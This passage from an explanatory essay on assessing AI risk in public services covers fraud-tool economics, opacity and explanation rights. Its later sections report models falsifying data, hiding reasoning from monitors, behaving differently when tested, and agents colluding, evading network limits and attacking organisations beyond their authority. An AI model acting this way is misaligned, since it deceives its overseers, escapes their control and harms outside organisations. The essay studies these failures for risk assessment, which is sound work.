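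The average is much weaker evidence about conditions that the cars have rarely met. If a dangerous situation arises once in 500 million miles, the chance of meeting none in 271.3 million miles is about 58 per cent, so a clean record would prove little. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats every mile as a separate test. If a thousand cars drive through the same power cut, the company learns how they handle one power cut. The mileage provides almost no evidence about how the cars handle snow.

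Some failures are also missing from the count. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where the problems behind the June and November recalls occurred. A car that stalls in a flooded street and forces other drivers around it, as happened in Austin, may do harm without crashing. An assessor would have to count delays, blocked roads and rescues separately.

### Tests an assessor can ask for

Breaking down results by subgroup and site is the easiest test, because it needs only a new table of results that already exist. Suppose the fraud tool wrongly flags 23 per cent of honest claims from people with irregular earnings and 3 per cent of the rest. If people with irregular earnings make 10 per cent of honest claims, the average error rate is 5 per cent, as the supplier reported. If a recession raises their share to 60 per cent, the average becomes 15 per cent. An agency with this table could have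 predicted that increase before buying the tool.

The table does not cover cases that are missing from the data, so the assessor also needs to stress-test the tool. The assessor can follow Sun and colleagues by leaving data from the last recession, or from one region, out of the training and then testing the tool on it. The assessor can also alter the inputs, for instance by deleting a month of income records or delaying an employer's returns.

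Staff can test tools built on language models by rewriting familiar cases. They can first change the names, the order of the facts and irrelevant details, none of which should affect the answer, and then change one fact that should. A tool that fails either part is relying on the familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues list language models among the systems that have had trouble outside their training data, but findings about one model may not apply to its successor, so the buyer should test the version it will use. Even then, good results are less reassuring if the model behaves differently when tested.

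A staged rollout is useful because no set of invented cases is complete. If the agency starts with 10 per cent of claims, a recession costs it about £2 million instead of £19.6 million. The agency also gives up 90 per cent of the gain in an ordinary year, so it should not stay at that stage permanently. Each new stage should add a condition, such as another region or season, and not just more of the same claims. Waymo's limits on driving on freeways and in bad weather follow the same principle, although the company imposed some of them only after its cars had problems.

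After that, the agency has to monitor the tool. The tool flags about 1,100 claims a week in ordinary times and about 3,000 a week in a recession, so a simple count would show that something had changed, but not whether fraud or false alarms had risen. A count might also miss a change in how signs relate to outcomes. Staff therefore need to investigate a random sample of claims thoroughly every month, including some that the tool did not flag.

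Monitoring is of little use unless somebody has decided in advance when to switch the tool off. Suppose the agency stops it three months into the recession and the losses build up evenly. The bad year then costs £4.9 million, and the five-year average rises from £0.225 million to £3.16 million. A false alarm that shut the tool for three months of an ordinary year would cost only £1.3 million, so the agency can set a fairly sensitive trigger. The agency should name the person who can switch the tool off and keep something to fall back on, because switching it off will be much harder if all the investigators have been dismissed.

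### People and older software fail too

A defender of AI can fairly reply that people and older programs also make mistakes in new conditions. The physics system, for example, missed far more of the heat records than the AI systems did. People also drive into floods, and the recall reports do not compare how often they do so with the rate for Waymo's cars. Without that comparison, a video of a robotaxi in a creek does not show that a human driver would have been safer.

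When vehicles share software, a fault can affect all of them, but the company can also fix them all quickly if it has a repair. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood. Nobody could have retrained the city's human drivers that fast.

The reply means that an assessor has to test the alternatives under the same bad year. The investigators in the fraud example were worth £4 million in an ordinary year, with 1,000 wrongful accusations. Suppose a recession triples their wrongful accusations, as it does the tool's. Because they handle far fewer claims than the tool, they are still worth £2 million that year and £3.6 million on average. The tool is worth more than the investigators only if the agency switches it off within about seven weeks of the recession starting.

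## Allowing for reasoning that cannot be inspected

The fraud tool's average gain of £0.225 million a year depends on the assumption that a wrongful accusation costs an honest claimant £1,000. That figure is reasonable only if the claimant can find out what the agency suspects and respond to it. A claimant who is given no reasons will probably take longer to clear her name, and may give up, so the figure should be higher.

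### Secrecy, missing reasons and inscrutable models

Sometimes the developer knows how a system works but keeps it secret. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes problems that this secrecy can hide. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one mistake, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of finding it. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

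Secrecy also makes accusations against a system hard to settle. The news organisation ProPublica built its own model to approximate COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin considers this inference a mistake, because two models can give similar results while using different information. If the formula had been public, anyone could have checked whether race was in it.

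In other cases, someone in the organisation knows the reasons for a decision but the affected person never learns them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who are not given reasons cannot challenge wrong decisions, and that the companies making those decisions may escape scrutiny. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*, a guide for companies from Austria's Sozialministerium, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. This problem can also arise without advanced AI, since a clerk can refuse an application without giving reasons.

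A model may be inscrutable, meaning nobody can say how it reached its output. The developer of a large neural network can print every number in it and still not know why it rejected a particular claim.

A buyer can deal with secrecy by requiring in the contract that independent auditors have access, and with missing reasons by paying staff to write them. Neither remedy makes an inscrutable model understandable, so a buyer faced with one has to choose a simpler model or rely on tests of what the model does.

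### Later discovery and wider uncertainty

Opacity hides other failures, so they last longer and are harder to rule out. Suppose a fault causes 200 wrong decisions a month, each harming one person. The fault harms 600 people if the agency finds and stops it after 3 months, but 4,800 if that takes 24 months. At £1,000 per person, the extra 21 months cost £4.2 million. If the chance of such a fault is one in ten, an audit that would reliably catch it after 3 months instead of 24 is worth up to £420,000.

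The assessor should count the months until the system stops, not just until the first complaint. Robodebt ran for almost three more years despite heavy criticism. Faults can also take longer to discover when a system gives no reasons for its decisions, because agencies learn about faults partly through appeals, and people who don't know what they are accused of are less likely to appeal.

Opacity also widens the range of possible results. Suppose one in ten fraud tools relies on a sign that will soon stop working, and an agency that buys one of these would lose £20 million. If staff can read a tool's rules, they can spot the bad tools and refuse them. Otherwise, they cannot separate good tools from bad, even with tests on past data, so every tool carries an expected loss of £2 million, including the sound ones. An assessor may therefore have to mark down a good system because nobody can show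 that it is good.

### The final balance of the fraud tool

Suppose the lack of reasons raises the cost of each wrongful accusation from £1,000 to £1,500. Over four ordinary years and one recession, the agency wrongly accuses an average of 13,860 people a year. The extra £500 each adds £6.93 million a year, which turns the average annual gain of £0.225 million into a loss of £6.705 million. The tool breaks even at about £1,016 per wrongful accusation, so it stops being worthwhile if the lack of reasons adds more than about £16 to that cost.

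The agency can compare its other options using the same figures. The calculation for the stricter setting assumes that a recession triples false flags there too.

| Average net result a year, £ million | Accused people get reasons | They get none |
|---|---|---|
| Tool at its original setting | 0.225 | −6.705 |
| Same, switched off three months into a recession | 3.161 | −1.541 |
| Tool at the stricter setting | 8.235 | 6.849 |
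| Human investigators | 3.600 | 2.900 |

The agency should reject the tool at its original setting. At the stricter setting, the tool is better than the investigators even if they give reasons and it does not. But it would wrongly accuse an average of 2,772 people a year, about twice as many as the investigators, and officials might reasonably decide that the extra money does not justify the additional wrongful accusations.

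Giving reasons is also worth paying for. At the stricter setting, it prevents £1.386 million of harm a year. Because the agency cannot tell which accusations are wrong, it would have to give reasons to all of the roughly 8,800 people it accuses. It could spend up to £158 on each person before the cost exceeded the value of the harm prevented.

### The text a model writes while working

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text offers a partial view into an otherwise inscrutable model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why it can be informative. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which processes each piece of text through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can return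 to an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. In a long enough calculation, the model therefore has to write down intermediate results.

On easier tasks, a model does not need to write out its reasoning and may do so only because of a tendency that later training could change. Even on hard tasks, it has to write out only part of its reasoning, so the text can look harmless while the harmful part is left out. Korbak and colleagues recommend having automated monitors read the text as an extra layer of protection, but warn that finding nothing suspicious is not strong evidence of safety.

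A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Since researchers cannot observe this directly, they plant a cue and check whether the model mentions using it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue changed the answer, another model judged whether the text acknowledged the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length, acknowledged it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When a user said that the answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", the models changed their answers but almost never gave the question as the reason.

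In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The test followed up a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young reports as finding rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Such figures are less exact than they look, since in earlier work Young judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

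*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ordinary questions without planted cues. It used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse, and looked for models that repeatedly gave the same answer to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that an Indian river was south of an Argentine salt flat, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Some of these may not be rationalisations, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls.

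The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a cue had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs of questions, most of which the model answered without difficulty.

A chain of thought that shows no improper influence is weak evidence that a particular decision was free of it. Suppose an irrelevant detail sways 10 per cent of decisions, and the influence is disclosed in 59 per cent of those cases. Among the decisions with no disclosure, 4.4 per cent were still swayed. If the influence is disclosed in only 25 per cent of cases, that figure rises to 7.7 per cent.

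The text can be much more useful for discovering a fault that affects many cases. If a fault sways 200 decisions a month and the text reveals it in only a quarter of them, that still leaves 50 cases in the first month where the fault is visible. Someone who reads enough of the texts could find it in weeks instead of two years, unless it is a kind of influence that models' texts almost never reveal.

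### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that the model has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can work out what a model did from the text and actions the monitor can see.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the tests behind this statement. In one type, a monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether a planted hint had changed the answer. Across all the tests, monitors that saw only the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty, that left out the evidence. The gap mostly closed when the chains were longer, except in tests involving destructive actions or a patient's opinion about a health question. Monitors that saw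 only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while those that saw both actions and the chain of thought generally did worse.

Two other changes weaken the case for relying on written reasoning. Astra can do many more tasks without writing any, and it is better at controlling what it writes. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), it followed instructions about their form or content 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text. OpenAI also stresses that its evidence of monitor evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade.

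OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol in other tests. The company replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 serious acts by Astra and 73 by Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor may also receive fewer flags. If the monitor missed slightly more than half of the acts by Astra that it would have caught in Sol, the two models would have behaved equally badly. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which a monitor can detect without the chain of thought, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. The count is weaker evidence about deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

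OpenAI warns that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. An agency that relies on reading a model's chain of thought should therefore make its contract conditional on a monitorability test of each new version.

### Models that recognise a test

If nobody can follow a model's reasoning, an assessor depends more on tests of its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, points out that safety tests rest on the unstated assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people may act differently because they know they are being studied.

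Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest reasoning effort, the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The lower rate may reflect a dramatic improvement, but it could also result from Astra becoming better at noticing tests. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

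Other research suggests that recognising a test does change a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that wrote that they were being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which manipulating a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. Safety scores can also be too low, since a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may be careless in ways it otherwise would not be.

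If models always wrote down that they had recognised a test, testers could discard those trials and the loss of evidence would be modest. A tester who finds no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Discarding half the trials raises that limit to about 0.6 per cent. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal states to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. That does not prove the models act on the difference. If they do, the tester cannot know which trials to discard, and running more of the same trials will not help.

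More realistic tests should help. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, far less often than in Apollo's invented scenarios. After OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness stated in the chain of thought does not explain its better behaviour. A benefits agency can likewise test its tool on old claims, as it would test its reviewers.

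### Simple models or trial evidence

Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by using models that people can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. It predicts that very few black boxes would pass this test.

The rule would sacrifice little accuracy if Rudin is right that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. Three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Understanding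 the results helped much more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

She also rejects the compromise of keeping a black box and adding a second program to explain it. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, but if the explanation matches only 90 per cent of the time, one in ten is wrong and the user does not know which.

Defenders of black-box AI can reply that medicine accepts treatments that work in trials even when their mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it helps, although scientists still do not fully understand how. By the same reasoning, refusing to use a tool that demonstrably gets better results harms the people it would have helped.

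This reply is convincing when a trial measures the outcome that matters, compares the tool with the best alternative, and covers cases like those the tool will meet. These conditions can be hard to satisfy. The sepsis alarm's accuracy varied widely between hospitals, and researchers had not established whether it saved lives. A trial of a model can also go out of date, because the supplier may change the model every few months, while a drug's formula stays the same. A good average result may be enough for a patient choosing a treatment, but a person accused of fraud needs to answer the specific accusation against her.

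Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions about people that rely on records, such as bail, credit and benefits. It is weaker for images, where she accepts that complex models have a large advantage. It is also weaker for speech and free text, since a short list of rules could not perform a task such as transcribing a probation meeting.

The fraud tool works from records, so the agency should at least ask for an interpretable version. At the stricter setting, each percentage point of fraud the tool misses costs £195,000 a year after review costs, while giving people reasons saves £1.386 million. The agency should therefore prefer an interpretable tool with the same rate of false flags, even if it catches 53 per cent of the fraud instead of 60.

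### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using a high-risk AI system. The right covers all but one of the categories of system listed in the Act's Annex III. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text, which requires the organisation to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements.

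It is not entirely clear when the Article 86 right to an explanation begins to apply. Under the amended Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027. An organisation would be prudent to offer explanations now, though a claimant may be unable to enforce the right until then.

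A commentary from AlgoSoc argues that the right may also have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and European data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

Article 86 mainly addresses missing reasons and does not clearly require anyone to trace the computation of a model that nobody understands. Suppose an agency tells a claimant that a program selected her claim and that an officer then found two months of wages she had not declared. She can answer with her payslips even if nobody knows why the program selected her. An agency that accuses people only on evidence an officer can write down may therefore avoid much of the extra £500 per wrongful accusation while still using a model it does not understand. The reasons it gives claimants would not show whether the program selects honest people from one group more often than others, so the agency would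 still have to count the false flags for each group.

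## Estimating the risk of losing human control

The housing chatbot in the first section had an invented 1 in 1,000 chance each year of acting beyond its authority before staff could stop it, and it would take a long time to learn from experience whether such a figure was right. For AI as a whole, there are now several known cases of agents exceeding their authority, but no known examples of the disasters people fear most. An assessor has to decide how much can be inferred from the known cases about the risk of those disasters.

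### Three degrees of lost control

"Loss of control" covers events that differ enormously in the harm they do. In a contained incident, a system acts outside its authorised scope, but people stop it and can repair the damage. In a serious accident, the system causes deaths or very large losses before people regain control. In a permanent loss of control, people never regain it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) further divides the worst outcomes into human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over civilisation's future. A permanent loss of control is closest to disempowerment, though it could also lead to the other two.

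Humans could lose control without an initial disaster if governments and companies handed decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a good reason, until they no longer had the skills or institutions to take those decisions back. A ministry that delegates decisions but can still overrule or replace its AI system remains in control. An assessor who looks only at incident reports would miss a gradual loss of control, because it would not produce any incidents.

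In Sienicki and Sienicki's account of the sudden route, an AI system's behaviour must have serious effects in the world, those effects must spread widely, attempts to intervene must fail, and people must be unable to recover from the resulting catastrophe. Each step needs its own evidence. A report that an agent broke into a company's computers is evidence about the first step, but provides almost none about the last. It is especially hard to argue that a catastrophe would cause extinction, because people live in many places and conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

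### What AI agents did in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

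Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

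On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got round a network restriction and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied similar behaviour in a simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

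Based on what the companies have disclosed, the real cases were contained incidents, and none was a serious accident or a permanent loss of control. However, "contained" overstates how well the July intrusion was controlled. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the intrusion ended, so the company's monitoring probably did not stop it. If the agents had been doing something more harmful, they would have had several days to do it.

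Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from the number of incidents because they do not know how many hours agents worked within their limits. The number is also a minimum, since companies may not notice or disclose every case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that incident records suffer from selective reporting. The records also often lack the detail an assessor needs to establish what the AI contributed and what people did.

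### Warnings or security failures

These incidents can be read as ordinary security failures. The companies were testing whether agents could hack, and gave those agents a way to reach real computers. Engineers know how to isolate a network, restrict permissions and raise an alarm when a program contacts an unfamiliar address. Anthropic described its tests as misconfigured, and a correct configuration might well have prevented the breaches.

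The incidents can also be read as warnings. Agents attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and hundreds of them worked together through an unauthorised channel. Isolation can fail if staff make a single configuration mistake and an agent finds it. A more capable agent would presumably find more of these mistakes and could do more with each.

Both readings can be true of the same incident, but they lead to different predictions. If ordinary engineering is enough, break-ins should become rarer once companies have fixed their test environments, and stay rare as the models improve. If the incidents are warnings, each fix should work for a while and then fail against a newer model.

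The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's September incident came two months after its July one, which suggests that the first fixes were not enough. But the September incident was much smaller, and OpenAI stopped the training run. In the British simulation, Astra attacked outside targets more than four times as often as its predecessor, Sol. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks, however, its monitor flagged fewer than half as many serious acts by Astra as by Sol. Astra may therefore behave better than Sol in routine work and worse in a simulated cyber operation without safeguards. An office that wants an agent for routine work should give more weight to the coding result, but also consider that Astra is harder to monitor.

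Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since there may still be a margin of safety. The idea is therefore of little use for calculating a probability, but it helps identify what to measure, such as how long staff take to notice that an agent has acted outside its scope and how long they then take to stop it.

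### Multiplying the conditions for an accident

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by drawing a fault tree. They start with the accident and work backwards to the conditions that would produce it. Jackson and colleagues trace the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety in the United States. Engineers multiply the probabilities of conditions that must occur together, and add the probabilities of conditions that would each be enough alone. Adding is accurate enough when all the probabilities are small.

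Suppose a serious accident with an AI agent needs three conditions: the agent leaves its authorised scope, it reaches a system it can use to do great damage, and people fail to stop it in time. If each has a 10 per cent chance in a given year and they are independent, the chance of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

The conditions are probably not independent. An agent skilled enough to reach a well-protected system may also be skilled enough to avoid detection. If people fail to stop it half the time when it reaches such a system, the chance of an accident rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent.

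The first condition, that some agent leaves its scope in a given year, was met at two leading companies in 2026, so an assessor can no longer put its chance at 10 per cent for the industry as a whole. If the chance is close to 100 per cent, both results are about ten times as high.

| Chance of a serious accident in a year | Conditions independent | People fail to stop half the agents that reach a dangerous system |
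|---|---|---|
| First condition at 10 per cent | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| First condition certain | 1% | 5% |

These probabilities are invented, but the table shows how much the answer depends on assumptions that a summary might not mention. The assessor also has to specify whether a probability applies to a year or to a single incident. If each of ten incidents a year has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a serious accident, the annual chance of at least one is about 9.6 per cent.

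Uncertainty about the conditions multiplies too. Suppose an expert puts the probability of each of the three conditions between 3 and 30 per cent. If the conditions are independent, the chance of an accident is between 0.0027 and 2.7 per cent. The top of that range is 1,000 times the bottom, and an assessor who reported only "0.1 per cent" would hide that uncertainty.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume independence, and the assumption is rarely justified. An AI system with skills useful for one stage of an attack usually has skills useful for the others too. Adding detail makes the problem worse, because a tree with 5 conditions has 10 pairs that might be connected, and one with 10 has 45. A more detailed tree can therefore look more rigorous while depending on more guesses.

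A Bayesian network deals with some of this by giving each condition a probability that depends on the others. The assessor can also add new evidence, such as a test result or an incident, without starting again. But if a condition depends on ten others, each either present or absent, the assessor needs 1,024 probabilities for that condition alone. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack and attackers responding.

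Assessors may also leave routes to an accident out of a fault tree, which in effect gives those routes a probability of zero. In cybersecurity, they can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nothing equivalent exists for loss of control. The workshop's participants concluded that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, but this is true only if the routes in the tree have sensible probabilities. An assessor who overestimates the probability of three routes and forgets ten others could produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

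### Asking 272 experts

If there are no data for the conditions in a fault tree, someone has to supply a judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected such judgements about AI through a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

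The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Its category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The experts put the chance of this causing a catastrophe within five years at about 17 per cent if governments and organisations carried on as they were, and at 9 per cent if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Assuming a constant rate, these are equivalent to about 3.7 and 1.9 per cent a year.

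A related category, AI with dangerous capabilities, got 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent with mitigation. This category includes deliberate misuse, so it matches loss of control less closely.

The 17 per cent figure is best understood as the chance of a serious accident or something worse, not as an estimate of a permanent loss of control. The study does not estimate serious accidents and worse outcomes separately. A faulty agent that cost the world's banks $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died and engineers switched it off the same afternoon. The category also covers small failures, and one panel member gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a live database while carrying out a task.

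Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for the danger from AI's capabilities. This interval describes the uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of expert opinion. With 120 experts, an interval that wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average itself. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low figures while a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts differed sharply over catastrophic outcomes. Some who commented on AI pursuing its own goals thought this implausible with current designs, while others thought it unlikely but rapidly catastrophic if it happened.

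The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. Some nominated themselves through a public form, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do that. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20 per cent of them completed the survey. Each expert rated the risks in their own field, which they may take more seriously than outsiders do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and note that in long-range forecasting, specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

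Earlier forecasting tournaments produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Much of the difference could come from their higher threshold of about 800 million deaths, instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with those on forecasting websites and found them broadly consistent, to within a factor of ten. This is weak reassurance, since a factor of ten either side of 17 per cent runs from 1.7 per cent to above 100 per cent.

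The fall from 17 to 9 per cent suggests the experts think precautions would help a great deal. But the survey did not specify the precautions, so each expert could have imagined different ones. The researchers add that the risks with the highest estimates also had the most room to fall. An assessor should not treat the difference as a measure of any particular safeguard's benefit.

The estimates for separate risks cannot simply be combined either. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. If each of the 18 had exactly that chance and they were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85 per cent. If the same event would trigger all of them, the probability would be 10 per cent. The experts were not asked which case is closer to the truth, and the study includes a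 warning not to infer that a catastrophe is likely.

Finally, the survey ended before the 2026 incidents. Respondents in a new round might give higher figures because agents have broken into real organisations, or lower ones because the incidents did little damage compared with the catastrophes in the question.

Some researchers have tried using language models in place of scarce and expensive experts. Jackson and colleagues cite promising results in which the models' estimates closely tracked human estimates, but warn that the method is circular. An assessor would be asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are, and a model that detected the purpose of the question might give a biased answer.

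### Writing scenarios and estimating their frequency

Fault trees and surveys cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep identifying new ones. The method is meant to overcome what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

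The proposal is modelled on American terrorism insurance. The federal programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive material over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has taken place, but insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

For AI, one group would write a similarly detailed scenario. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and how much it would cost. An agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result, and commission the next scenario. In each round, the groups would describe and price a danger that nobody had imagined before.

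The statistical model behind this is a standard one in insurance. Events arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is

Expected loss = *λ*₁*ξ*₁ + *λ*₂*ξ*₂ + …

where *λ* is the average number of events of each kind per year and *ξ* the average loss from one of them.

Suppose the underwriters consider two scenarios. In one, an AI agent disables a hospital group's records, which they expect once in 20 years at a cost of £50 million. In the other, agents disrupt payments between banks, which they expect once in 200 years at a cost of £4 billion. The expected loss is £2.5 million a year from the hospital failure and £20 million from the payments failure, or £22.5 million in total. The chance of at least one of these events in ten years is 1 − *e*^(−0.55), or about 42 per cent, but the chance of a payments failure is only about 5 per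 cent.

If neither event had happened in three years of using such agents, the true rate could still be as high as about one a year, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. An analyst who relied on that history would estimate the rate at zero, while the scenario method would at least give her a better estimate.

The example also shows the method's weakness. The payments failure accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the expected loss, and its frequency is what the underwriters know least about. If their estimate of that frequency is off by a factor of ten, the total expected loss could be as low as £4.5 million or as high as £202.5 million.

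Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, which is sensible because people who have spent weeks on a story are poor judges of how likely it is. They also argue that detail can calm exaggerated fears, since an underwriter who sees every step can see where somebody would have intervened. But detail can also exaggerate fears, because a vivid account feels more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes the event less probable. "Agents disrupt payments on a Tuesday in March" can't be more likely than "agents disrupt payments". The underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of the whole class of events that a scenario represents, and the agency has to make sure the classes don't overlap, or it will count some losses twice.

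The paper shows mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined events underestimates the risk. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it measures her error against the scenario-based estimate, not the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses are not checked against reality. They first assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. But underwriters who have read the same reports and share the same fears may all err in the same direction, so the paper also considers what happens when they are too anxious.

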